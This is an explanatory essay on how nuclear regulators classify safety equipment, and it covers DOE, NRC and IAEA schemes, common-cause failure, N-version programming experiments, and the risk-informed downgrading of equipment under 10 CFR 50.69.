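The safe works only if technicians keep no more than one kilogram of powder outside it. This rule protects the neighbour as much as the steel does, so the owner has to credit it as a specific administrative control. The technicians need a scale to follow the rule. If a faulty scale would make the rule fail, the owner must classify the scale too, or justify leaving it out.

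DOE restricts when analysts may count such rules. In the unmitigated analysis, they may include a limit on the stock of material but not a limit on combustible material, even if the owner offers to make that limit a specific administrative control. DOE reasons that including the combustible limit could remove a large fire from the analysis, so the owner would never have to consider sprinklers or fire walls. The owner can still credit the limit later, when choosing between it and the available equipment under the hierarchy of controls.

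General safety programmes, such as training or maintenance, are a weaker form of protection, and DOE does not accept them as a substitute for a specific rule. The safety analysis for the underground waste tanks at Hanford, in Washington State, relied on such a programme to protect an assumption about what the waste contained. The estimated doses from accidents depended on that assumption, and some of the accidents were serious enough to require safety significant controls. According to the staff report that Connery enclosed, the contractor told the board's staff that it planned to turn the assumption into a specific administrative control, which the staff called a best practice.

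### Technical safety requirements

After grading the controls, the owner writes technical safety requirements for what each control must do in daily operation and submits them to DOE for approval. Their form depends on the control. In the invented building, the safe would be a design feature, so its construction would have to stay as described in the analysis. The filters would have a limiting condition for operation, which is the lowest performance allowed by the analysis, and a surveillance requirement for how and when staff must test them. A limiting control setting fixes the point at which an automatic device must act.

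The strictest kind, a safety limit, caps a quantity such as pressure or temperature that could break a safety class barrier if it rose too high. DOE expects an operator who exceeds a safety limit to bring the facility to a safe and stable condition, by shutting it down completely if necessary, and to get DOE's permission before restarting.

### Power reactors in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States, and its long-standing definition of safety-related equipment is in section 50.2 of its regulations. The definition covers equipment that a plant relies on during and after its design basis events, which are the accidents and disturbances that the designers must plan for. To qualify, the equipment must serve at least one of three functions:

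- keeping intact the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water under pressure;
- shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down;
- preventing or limiting accidents that could give people off the site doses comparable to the NRC's guideline figures.

Only the last function refers to a dose, and the guideline for newer plants is again 25 rem. A pump needed to shut down the reactor is safety-related without any calculation of the dose to neighbours. The definition also has no grades, so an item is either safety-related or not, although the NRC has since added optional categories based on risk.

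### The IAEA grades the function first

DOE and the NRC both label equipment. The IAEA's *Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2014 guide intended mainly for new reactors, starts with the functions the equipment performs. Every reactor has to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat and confine radioactive material. Designers list the functions that accomplish these three tasks and assign each function to a category from 1 (highest) to 3.

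A safety function's category depends on how bad the consequences would be if it failed, how often it would be needed, and whether it brings the reactor under control or keeps it safe afterwards. An emergency shutdown belongs in category 1 if its failure could release more radioactive material than the regulator accepts for a design basis accident. A function that removes heat over the following days belongs in category 2, even if its failure would be equally harmful.

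Each piece of equipment then starts in the class with the same number as its function, or in the highest of those classes if it serves several functions. Designers can move it down if there is enough time before the reactor needs it and they can demonstrate that it will be reliable, for example because staff could repair it in that time. Some items have no separate function to grade. A reactor vessel only has to stay intact, so designers class it directly by what would happen if it broke.

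Because the IAEA takes accident frequency into account, equipment that limits the very worst accidents can face lighter design rules than equipment for less severe but more frequent ones. DOE's dose test would not produce this result.

### One item, three labels

Suppose a reactor has a diesel-driven pump that its operators would use only if all the main emergency cooling pumps failed. Under the NRC's definition, this pump would normally not be safety-related, because the analysis of design basis events relies on the main pumps. The NRC can still regulate it under other rules. The pump is in class 2 under the IAEA's guide because it backs up a category 1 function and helps prevent the core from melting. DOE's standard does not cover reactors, but by its reasoning the pump would probably be safety significant as a major contributor to defence in depth.

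The three also differ over equipment that protects only workers, such as a shielding wall inside the plant. None of the NRC's three functions is about workers, so the wall is not safety-related. The IAEA would put it in class 3 if its loss could expose workers to more than the authorised dose. DOE would classify it as safety significant if the exposure could be serious. Reactor equipment listed as "not safety-related" may therefore still be important to safety.

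### The objection that caution classifies too much

One complaint about DOE's method is that the effects of its cautious assumptions multiply together. The method usually assumes that the imaginary neighbour stays outdoors in the centre of the plume for two hours, in weather that would produce a higher dose only about 5 per cent of the time, after a fire that has reached all the powder. If five of the inputs for the invented building were each twice too high, the true dose would be the calculated 66 rem divided by 32, or about 2 rem, which is below the level at which DOE expects the owner to consider safety class controls. The owner would then be taking on the burdens of credited controls for a hazard that did not justify them.

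Regulators take the complaint seriously. In autumn 2024 DOE was starting a round of meetings with users of the standard, and the staff report gives over-conservatism as an example of the problems DOE wanted to hear about. The IAEA warns against "over-categorization". To avoid it, designers may assume that every other independent function works correctly when they grade a function for disturbances expected during a plant's lifetime. The same assumption hid the 66 rem in the invented building, where each control looked unnecessary because the other was working. The IAEA's version is safer because it covers only these milder events, but it still depends on the functions being truly independent.

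The objection is stronger against the inputs than against the assumption that no control works. DOE lets analysts replace most of its default values if they give a technical basis, and propose a weather model for their own site. An owner who thinks 66 rem is too high can therefore correct the calculation without counting the filters. For accidents that start inside the facility, DOE also accepts a probabilistic risk assessment as support for a different decision if safety class controls would be too costly or impractical. Inputs that are off by a factor of two matter only when the dose is near a threshold.

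Classifying too much equipment wastes money, and the test records will show equipment that never causes trouble. An owner who classifies too little may not find out, because ordinary equipment does not get the tests that would reveal the mistake.

Milder assumptions have drawbacks too, as an accidental release of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, showed at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Some of the gas went up the stack, came back in through the ventilation intake, and may have exposed workers. The contractor decided that the release did not call its safety analysis into question, because the weather that day was outside the analysis's assumptions. But the analysis was based on 50th-percentile weather, which real conditions exceed about half the time.

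## Why layers that look separate fail together

Suppose a petrol tank has two high-level trips, and each fails on one demand in a hundred. Multiplying the two figures suggests that both will fail on one demand in 10,000. The full rule has an extra condition in it:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

If two trips each fail once in a hundred demands, multiplying those rates predicts that both will fail on one demand in 10,000. This is correct only if the trips fail independently. If the second trip fails on six in a hundred of the occasions when the first has failed, both fail on six demands in 10,000, which is six times as often as the owner expects. Testing each trip separately won't reveal this, because each still fails once in a hundred demands overall.

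### What separate layers can share

The two trips may read the same float or depend on the same power supply. If each has its own controller, both may run the same program, with the same mistake in it. If they use the same model of switch, a design flaw like the Buncefield test lever affects both. A fire or flood can reach both at once.

A maintenance crew can also repeat one error on every redundant component. In May 1983, mechanics in Miami fitted new magnetic plugs, which catch metal fragments in engine oil, to all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. They left the rubber seals off every plug, and all three engines lost oil in flight. The flight crew restarted one engine and landed.

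The hardest shared cause to find is a wrong belief about the hazard. The defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan relied on one estimate of how high a tsunami could be. In March 2011 the water rose to more than twice that height and knocked out nearly all the backup generators, either directly or by flooding their switchgear. Routine tests of the generators could not have exposed the mistake, because the generators themselves worked.

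### Redundancy, diversity, separation and independent checking

Redundancy means having more than one item that can do the job. It protects well against random wear, since two switches seldom wear out in the same week, but not against a design flaw that every copy contains.

Diversity means doing the same job in different ways, for instance with a float switch and a radar gauge. The design criteria in the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) require a reactor to have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different design principles, one of which must use control rods.

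Physical separation puts distance or a barrier between redundant systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the sealing foam around some cables. Cables for systems meant to back each other up ran close together, and the fire disabled the emergency core cooling of one reactor.

The people who check the layers need to be independent too. A second inspector who sees the first one's signature may look less carefully, and one who learned from the same faulty manual may miss the same defect.

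A plant usually needs several measures to keep its protection layers from failing together. A float switch and a radar gauge on the same bracket can burn in the same fire, and identical switches on opposite sides of a tank share any design flaw. Analysts look for such links when they apply the tests for an independent protection layer, but the tests don't quantify the links that remain.

### The beta-factor model

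The beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear reliability work in the 1970s, supplies that number in a simple way. It splits each channel's probability of failure, P, into a part that belongs to that channel alone and a part that it shares with the others. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel at once, so for two channels:

chance that both fail = ((1 − β) × P)² + β × P

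If each channel fails on 1 per cent of demands (P = 0.01) and 5 per cent of those failures are shared (β = 0.05), separate failures disable both channels on 0.0095² ≈ 0.00009 of demands, and shared failures do so on 0.0005. The pair therefore fails on about 0.0006 of demands, against 0.0001 if the channels were independent. The same calculation applies when the owner adds more channels, any one of which can stop the flow.

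| Number of channels | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00050 |

The second channel helps a great deal, but the third and fourth add almost nothing because they cannot reduce the shared 0.0005. The owner would do better to keep two channels and halve β, perhaps by using a different type of switch in one. That would bring the pair down to about 0.00035.

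β is usually a judgement. IEC 61508, the general standard behind the process industry's IEC 61511, has a checklist that awards points for such things as separation, diversity and training. The values it gives for a pair of channels run from 0.5 to 10 per cent. Across that range, the pair in this example would fail on anything from 0.00015 to 0.0011 of demands. An owner who claims a figure near the bottom should therefore be able to show what earned it. Even a rough β is more honest than leaving it out, which amounts to setting it at zero.

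### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software doesn't wear out. It fails because of mistakes in the program or its specification, so two identical copies will fail on the same input. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Much of the case for the method assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

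In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs from one specification, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote another eighteen. Each program had to read radar echoes for a simplified anti-missile system and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and they emailed their questions so that nobody got a hint in conversation.

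Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each input required 241 true-or-false answers, and a single wrong one counted as a failure. The researchers estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about 20 years of service.

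Individually, the 27 programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is sound in pure mathematics but gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and every shared fault that the researchers had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion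 Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

Voting still made failures roughly eighteen times less frequent. About five years later, Knight and Leveson reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three. If the failures had been independent, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001. A designer who multiplied the individual failure rates would therefore have overstated the improvement by a factor of more than thirty.

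### The criticism and the reply

Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. These critics argued that the 1986 programs came from a casual classroom process, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The average failure rate in one of those experiments was 0.27, though they acknowledged that its inputs may have been chosen for difficulty.

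They also doubted that more testing would remove shared faults in particular. In a separate study of eight programs, Leveson and a colleague had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made programs fail together. A plausible reason is that testers tend to overlook the same cases as programmers.

The critics also had their own results from a UCLA study of six programs written in six languages, where only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested whether the failures were independent. They also considered the six designs practically the same, because the study's 64-page specification laid down the algorithms in detail.

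Better evidence came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, later published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its results were also inconsistent with the assumption that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, had been on the team.

One criticism of the 1986 experiment applies only to systems that can stop safely. Mark Joseph, another of the former students, said that a voting system gives a wrong output only if a majority of its programs make similar errors, while the experiment counted any case in which a majority failed, even if their errors differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer when one is needed has failed. That is right for a system with no safe way to stop. But Swedish railways ran two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals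 red whenever they gave different outputs. For a railway, two programs that fail in different ways are much less dangerous than two that give the same wrong answer.

The experimenters acknowledged that the programs were short, the programmers were students, and the result applied to one problem. They claimed only that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than independence predicts, not that the method never works. Their critics offered no experiment in which failures had passed a test of independence. Such an experiment may be impossible for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates these systems need.

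Cost used to discourage people from writing many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification. This makes shared faults a more pressing problem, since programs from one model could easily have more in common than programs written by students on opposite coasts.

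### Why careful isolation does not produce independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that perfect isolation is not enough to prevent shared faults, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification. For any input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is the failure rate of a typical program, p. If two programs are picked separately at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging this over the inputs gives:

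chance that both fail = p² + the variance of θ

The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero, and multiplication gives the right answer, only if every input is equally hard. For example, suppose a tenth of the inputs are tricky, a tenth of programs fail on each tricky input, and no program fails on the rest. A typical program then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of inputs. Two independently written programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, ten times the 0.0001 that multiplication gives.

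Eckhardt and Lee worked through an invented case in which a typical program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Taking a majority vote of five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen more than 100,000-fold. To get below one failure in a billion, a designer would need 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

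Adding versions can make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of programmers get an input wrong, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority on that input. In one of their examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when more were added. They had no data on how hard real inputs are, so these figures show what can happen but not how often it does.

The result is also an average over all the programs people might write. Two particular programs could fail on entirely different inputs, and so fail together less often than independent programs would. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the average pair can also do better than independence. This is a reason to choose the differences on purpose instead of hoping that separate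 teams will produce them.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse.

### How US nuclear regulation treats digital failures

A reactor's protection system has several channels that detect dangerous conditions and shut the reactor down. The worry that one cause could disable all of them dates from the 1960s, and digital equipment has added to it. Older analogue systems generally used separate wiring and circuits for each function, whereas digital systems often run many functions on shared computers, and their redundant channels may run identical software. The NRC considers all but the simplest digital systems too complex to test fully.

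Under a policy the NRC set in 1993, an applicant had to analyse what would happen if a shared fault occurred during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one that would protect the plant. This backup did not have to be safety-related. An ordinary system of decent quality and different design might avoid a fault that a second safety-related system with the same software could share.

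The applicant could use realistic assumptions in this analysis instead of the usual cautious ones, because the NRC treats such failures as less likely than the accidents a plant must be designed for. The policy also required control-room displays and manual controls that were independent of the digital system and different from it.

In August 2022, the NRC's staff asked the commissioners for more flexibility. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076) proposed letting applicants use risk assessment to show that a shared failure mattered little. Applicants could also rely on other design measures instead of a diverse automatic backup if they showed that those measures were adequate.

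The staff wrote, however, that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of shared digital failures reliably. An applicant may assume a cautiously high probability and calculate how much the failure would add to the plant's risk. But for the most important equipment, the staff would not approve a numerical claim that good design had made the failure less likely.

The commissioners approved the proposal with edits on 25 May 2023, and the NRC's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) gives the final text. It has four points:

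- The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity in proportion to the risk.
- The applicant must analyse each possible shared failure, using realistic assumptions, risk assessment or both.
- The applicant must show that each failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little risk. If a failure is significant and other measures are not shown to be adequate, the plant needs a diverse backup.
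- The control room must have independent and diverse displays and manual controls, unless the applicant proposes another approach and the plant is comparably safe.

The exception in the last point went further than the staff had asked. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, had wanted risk assessment to apply to that point too. The staff had called that impractical because, without such controls, operators could not run critical safety functions by hand if the digital system failed.

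There is a reasonable case for the change, since a diverse backup costs money and brings its own faults. But the change relies more on engineers' judgement that they have found and dealt with the shared faults, and the 1986 experiment suggests that such judgement can be too optimistic.

The NRC issued guidance for its reviewers in May 2024, and its staff declined to limit the guidance to safety-related equipment. In December 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed changing the surrounding rules to adopt the 2018 edition of the main standard for reactor safety systems. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a much broader overhaul of licensing, which according to Power Magazine includes wider use of risk-based alternatives to prescriptive requirements.

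Operating experience confirms that the problem is real but does not show how large it is. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, describes a study of digital failures that US plants reported between January 2005 and May 2016. Of 97 events, 18 were potential or confirmed common-cause failures. This 19 per cent share is not an estimate of β, because some of the 18 were only potential cases and the total number of failures is unknown, as plants do not report every minor fault.

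### When another layer makes things worse

At worst, the added layers discussed so far have usually provided less protection than their owners expected. Some writers on accidents argue that adding a layer can also cause harm.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly linked that operators have no time to work out what is happening. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they will eventually occur. Each new safety device adds parts and connections, which create more ways for failures to combine.

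The builders of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, for example, lined the bottom of the vessel with zirconium plates as an extra precaution against melted fuel. The plates were passive, the kind of control that the usual hierarchy favours. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could check whether an attack had destroyed the station if contact was lost. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with nuclear weapons aboard. If it had hit the station, commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for an attack, and the bomber meant to check would have been lost too.

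In a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. First, backups can fail from a shared cause, or one of them can trigger an accident. Second, people may do less because they assume somebody else is watching. Third, an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks, which can offset the benefit of the extra layer.

Leveson, who co-authored the 1986 experiment, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can also happen when every component does what its designers specified, because the specifications don't fit together or don't fit the situation. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 touched down on a wet runway with its weight mostly on one set of wheels. A safeguard meant to stop the crew from deploying certain brakes in flight did not register the landing for about nine seconds, and the plane overran the runway, killing two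 people. The sensors worked, so a second set of the same sensors would have produced the same readings, and no failure probability for either set would have predicted the crash.

Perrow's critics reply that he never gave a reliable way to measure complexity or tight coupling, so it is easy to call a system accident-prone after it has had an accident. Perrow accepted that most accidents begin with ordinary component failures, which redundancy handles well.

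Another reply comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations with unusually good safety records. On US aircraft carriers they found several people watching the same landing, each able to call it off, and this overlap seemed to make the work safer. But carrier crews practise constantly and see at once when a check has failed. Staff at a plant may wait decades for a real demand on a trip, so they are much less likely to notice that everyone has been relying on someone else.

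Leveson's argument does not rule out protection layers. A containment wall holds spilled petrol whether a broken gauge or a bad specification caused the spill, if the wall is sound and the spill is no larger than the designers expected. Her argument is strongest against layers that share sensors, or assumptions about the situation, with the system they protect.

Engineers can answer part of Perrow's objection by asking what new accident each layer could cause. The NRC guidance does this for digital systems, where a shared fault can disable equipment and can also cause spurious trips and other false actions. Reviewers treat a false action as the possible start of an accident. The method can only cover interactions that somebody thinks of, and nobody had allowed for a loose plate at Fermi 1.

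## How equipment is moved into a lower safety class

A valve can lose its safety credit without any physical change when its owner revises an analysis, credits another control instead or adopts a new classification rule. After this reclassification, the valve needs fewer tests and less paperwork. Any harm comes later, if the owner tests the valve less often or replaces it with a cheaper model.

### Four ways to lose credit

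Equipment can move to a lower safety class when a new analysis lowers the estimated harm. In the invented plutonium building, a fire that reached 10 kilograms of powder would give the neighbour 66 rem, well above DOE's guideline of 25. If the owner shows that the building never needs more than three kilograms, the neighbour's dose falls to about 20 rem and the fireproof safe no longer has to be safety class. It would still be safety significant, because a worker 100 metres away would receive about 139 rem. The strictest design rules would no longer apply, including the rule that no single fault may disable active equipment. A reviewer should ask what keeps the stock at three kilograms, because a written limit would itself need to be credited as a safety control. The reviewer might also ask whether the owner revised every doubtful input or only those that lower the dose.

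Equipment can move to a lower class when another control is credited in its place. The filters alone would reduce the neighbour's dose to 0.66 rem, so the owner could credit them and stop crediting the safe. The owner would then no longer have to keep the safe built as the analysis describes, or enforce the limit on how much powder may stay outside it. The owner should have to show that the filters work in every accident for which it credited the safe. An earthquake, for example, might cut the power to the fans but leave the safe standing. The owner should also upgrade and test the filters before relaxing any requirement on the safe.

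A rule can replace credited equipment, for instance a limit on combustible material in place of sprinklers. The owner could then stop the tests required for credited sprinklers, but would have to train staff and inspect the rooms. DOE wants written technical reasons for such a choice. Records of how often staff have broken similar limits would be better evidence than the limit itself. For risk-based changes, the NRC has a similar principle against relying too much on programmes to make up for weak design.

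Finally, the classification rule can change while the building, the hazard and the calculated dose stay the same. The owner then has no new facts to present, so the regulator that wrote the rule has to provide the evidence. That evidence should cover what happens when many items move down together, because a new rule can affect hundreds at once.

### The American rule for power reactors

The best-documented change of this last kind is section 50.69 of the NRC's regulations, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, which dates from November 2004. Adoption is optional. Owners who adopt it keep the old label of safety-related equipment, meaning equipment that the plant relies on in its design basis events, and then sort everything again by its importance to risk, which gives four risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

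| Class | Safety-related? | Important to risk? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Yes | Yes | Keeps its duties |
| RISC-2 | No | Yes | Gains monitoring and failure reports |
| RISC-3 | Yes | No | Loses most special requirements |
| RISC-4 | No | No | Remains ordinary equipment |

The NRC calls the important items "safety significant". The term covers any function whose loss could seriously affect defence in depth, safety margins or risk, and is unrelated to DOE's grade of the same name.

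For RISC-3 equipment, the owner may drop:

- the NRC's quality assurance rules for nuclear equipment;
- formal proof that electrical equipment will survive the conditions of an accident, such as heat and steam;
- prescribed tests and engineering methods for earthquakes;
- the standard programme of in-service tests, and much of the inspection and repair code;
- most monitoring under the NRC's maintenance rule;
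- event reports to the NRC;
- leak tests on certain small pipes and valves in the containment wall.

The equipment must stay in the plant and still be able to perform its function in an accident, including an earthquake. The owner must inspect and test it periodically and correct faults promptly, but largely chooses how. The standard of proof is "reasonable confidence". The NRC called this standard reduced but acceptable when it published the rule as *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004).

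### Two measures of importance

The usual arithmetic comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), which the NRC accepted in a trial guide, *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*. It starts from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure rates of equipment and people to estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core. Analysts run the model with an item always failed and again with the item perfect, and calculate two numbers:

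risk achievement worth = risk with the item failed ÷ base risk

Fussell-Vesely importance = (base risk − risk with the item perfect) ÷ base risk

Risk achievement worth shows how much the plant depends on an item. It is the plant's risk if the item is assumed to have failed, divided by today's risk. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of today's risk that involves the item's failure. An item counts as important if its risk achievement worth is above 2 or its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005.

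Suppose the model estimates one core damage accident in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year. If a certain valve is failed, the figure rises to 0.000015, so the ratio is 1.5. If the valve never fails, the figure falls to 0.00000997, so the share is 0.00000003 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.003. Both results are below their thresholds, so the valve becomes a candidate for RISC-3.

A reviewer can also use the two results to calculate the valve's failure probability in the model. Dividing the share by the ratio minus one gives 0.003 ÷ 0.5 = 0.006, or roughly six failures per thousand demands. The reviewer can then compare that figure with the plant's test records.

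Analysts run the same calculation for large early releases of radioactivity, and they also test groups of items that could fail together. In the Institute's example, a valve has a ratio of 1.7 on its own, but the ratio is 54 if it and two similar valves all fail to open. The threshold for such shared failures is 20, so all three valves count as important. An analyst who looked only at single failures would have missed the high shared-failure ratio, though the valve's share, 0.011, was high enough to flag it anyway.

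The thresholds are conventions that the Institute took from earlier applications, and they are relative to the plant's own risk. An item with a share of 0.004 passes whether the plant's base risk is 0.00001 or 0.0001 a year, though it contributes ten times as much risk at the higher figure. A pessimistic estimate can also make items look less important. If a cautious flood calculation inflates the base risk, for example, every item that plays no part in floods has a smaller share of it. Under the guideline, analysts should repeat the calculation without the flood.

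### The checks after the arithmetic

Equipment with a low score must pass further checks before it can be downgraded. Analysts repeat the scoring with human error and shared failures set high and then low, and with no equipment out for maintenance. They consider fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown periods separately. If a plant has no full risk model for one of these, analysts use the guideline's cruder screening method and keep everything it relies on in the upper classes. For a safety-related item, they then assume that it and any identical backups in the same class have failed, and check whether other equipment would still do the job.

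The results go to a panel of at least five experts, who between them must know plant operation, design, the plant's systems, safety analysis and risk assessment. The panel can move an item to a higher class. It cannot move one down against the result of the main risk model or the defence-in-depth check, but it can send back an evaluation it thinks is wrong. It has more freedom over an item flagged only by a fire or earthquake model, or by one of the tests with altered assumptions. Members aim for consensus, but a simple majority is enough.

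The people who classify the equipment normally work for the plant, which saves money when an item moves to a lower class. The NRC approves the plant's classification process in advance and leaves decisions about individual items to the owner. The written reasons for those decisions are therefore important, and the rule requires the owner to record them before dropping any requirement.

### Why small items matter together

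The importance measures give the effect of changing one item while everything else stays the same, but reclassification changes many items at once, and their small contributions add up.

Suppose the owner downgrades 100 items like the valve in the example, each with a share of 0.003, and none of them backs up another. If one item becomes five times as likely to fail, the plant's risk rises by four times 0.003, or 1.2 per cent. If all 100 do, the risk rises by 120 per cent, from 0.00001 to 0.000022 a year. That adds 0.000012 a year, and the NRC doesn't normally consider changes that add more than 0.00001.

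The effect is larger when items back each other up. If two independent valves each become five times as likely to fail, they become 25 times as likely to both fail. Each valve may have looked unimportant only because the other was working, as with the safe and the filters in the plutonium building.

The sensitivity study is meant to catch this. Analysts raise the failure probability of every downgraded item in the model at the same time, typically by a factor of 3 to 5, and compare the added risk with the NRC's limits. If the added risk is too high, they can lower the threshold for the share, for instance to 0.0025. The valve in the example, with a share of 0.003, would then return to the higher safety class.

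The Nuclear Energy Institute considers such a general decline extremely unlikely because the owner would notice the failures and act long before it was complete. That is plausible for gradual wear in equipment that staff test often. But moving a simple device from yearly tests to one every five years would be enough to use up the whole allowance of a factor of 5. Under the guideline, the chosen factor must also not push the plant past the NRC's limits. An owner could therefore pick a factor because it gives an acceptable answer, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that the new tests and suppliers will keep the increase in failures below it.

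The study is also weak on failures shared between different systems. Risk models normally leave these out, on the grounds that different designs and working conditions make them negligible. But the rule lets an owner install the same cheaper parts in several systems, which could cause those systems to fail together. The guideline acknowledges this danger and relies on later monitoring to catch it.

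The other weakness is that equipment can work in a clean, cool room but fail in hot steam. A valve with the wrong seal might pass every routine test and then fail whenever an accident fills the room with steam. Its chance of failure would then be 1 instead of 0.006, more than 160 times as high. The NRC acknowledged in 2004 that it had created many of the special requirements because direct tests could not show that equipment would work in an accident. An owner who drops the formal proof should therefore have evidence beyond a good test record that the equipment will work in accident conditions.

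### Monitoring after the downgrade

Owners must review plant changes and operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages, usually every three or four years. If downgraded equipment fails more often than the analysis assumed, they must change its treatment or its class. The Institute's guideline recommends a closer look when a group of similar items fails more than twice as often as expected, so that the owner can act before the increase reaches the factor used in the sensitivity study.

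Such a change is hard to detect in reliable equipment. Suppose an owner tests each of 100 downgraded valves once a year, and the valves fail 0.6 per cent of tests. The owner expects about two failures in three years, and four would trigger the closer look. If the true failure rate had tripled, the owner would still see three or fewer failures about one time in five. Larger groups and longer records make the change easier to detect, if the owner keeps testing.

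NRC inspectors follow a 2021 procedure to check that owners collect and use these data. Owners must report events that stop RISC-1 or RISC-2 equipment from performing an important function. They don't have to file such a report when a RISC-3 item fails, so the rule removes much of the public evidence that could show whether it works.

### South Texas and Vogtle

The South Texas Project, a nuclear plant with two reactors, tried this approach before the rule existed. In March 1996 its operator asked to apply lighter quality assurance to safety-related equipment that contributed little to risk, and the NRC agreed in November 1997. The operator then judged many items to be of low importance, but saved less than it had hoped because replacement parts were still expensive. They had to meet separate rules for accident conditions, earthquakes and pressure equipment. The operator asked for exemption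 from those rules in July 1999, and the NRC approved the request in August 2001.

According to the NRC, this experience was a main reason for writing section 50.69. The experience shows that the cost of a safety class comes from many overlapping requirements, so removing one may save little. It is not evidence that the downgraded equipment stayed reliable.

Adoption was slow. Vogtle in Georgia became the first plant approved to use the new rule in December 2014, ten years after the NRC issued it.

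### The case for reclassification

The old list of safety-related equipment is based on accidents that regulators chose before they had much operating experience. By 2005 American reactors had run for more than 2,700 reactor-years, and risk assessments showed that some safety-related equipment hardly affected the chance of core damage. The paperwork for this equipment leaves engineers less time for more important work.

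The assessments also found important equipment with no special status. A diesel-driven backup pump for emergency cooling normally isn't safety-related, but a plant that used section 50.69 might well put it in RISC-2. The owner would then have to monitor it, check that its maintenance supports the reliability assumed in the risk model, and report failures. Reclassification could easily make a plant safer overall, even if only ten neglected pumps moved up while a thousand minor valves moved down.

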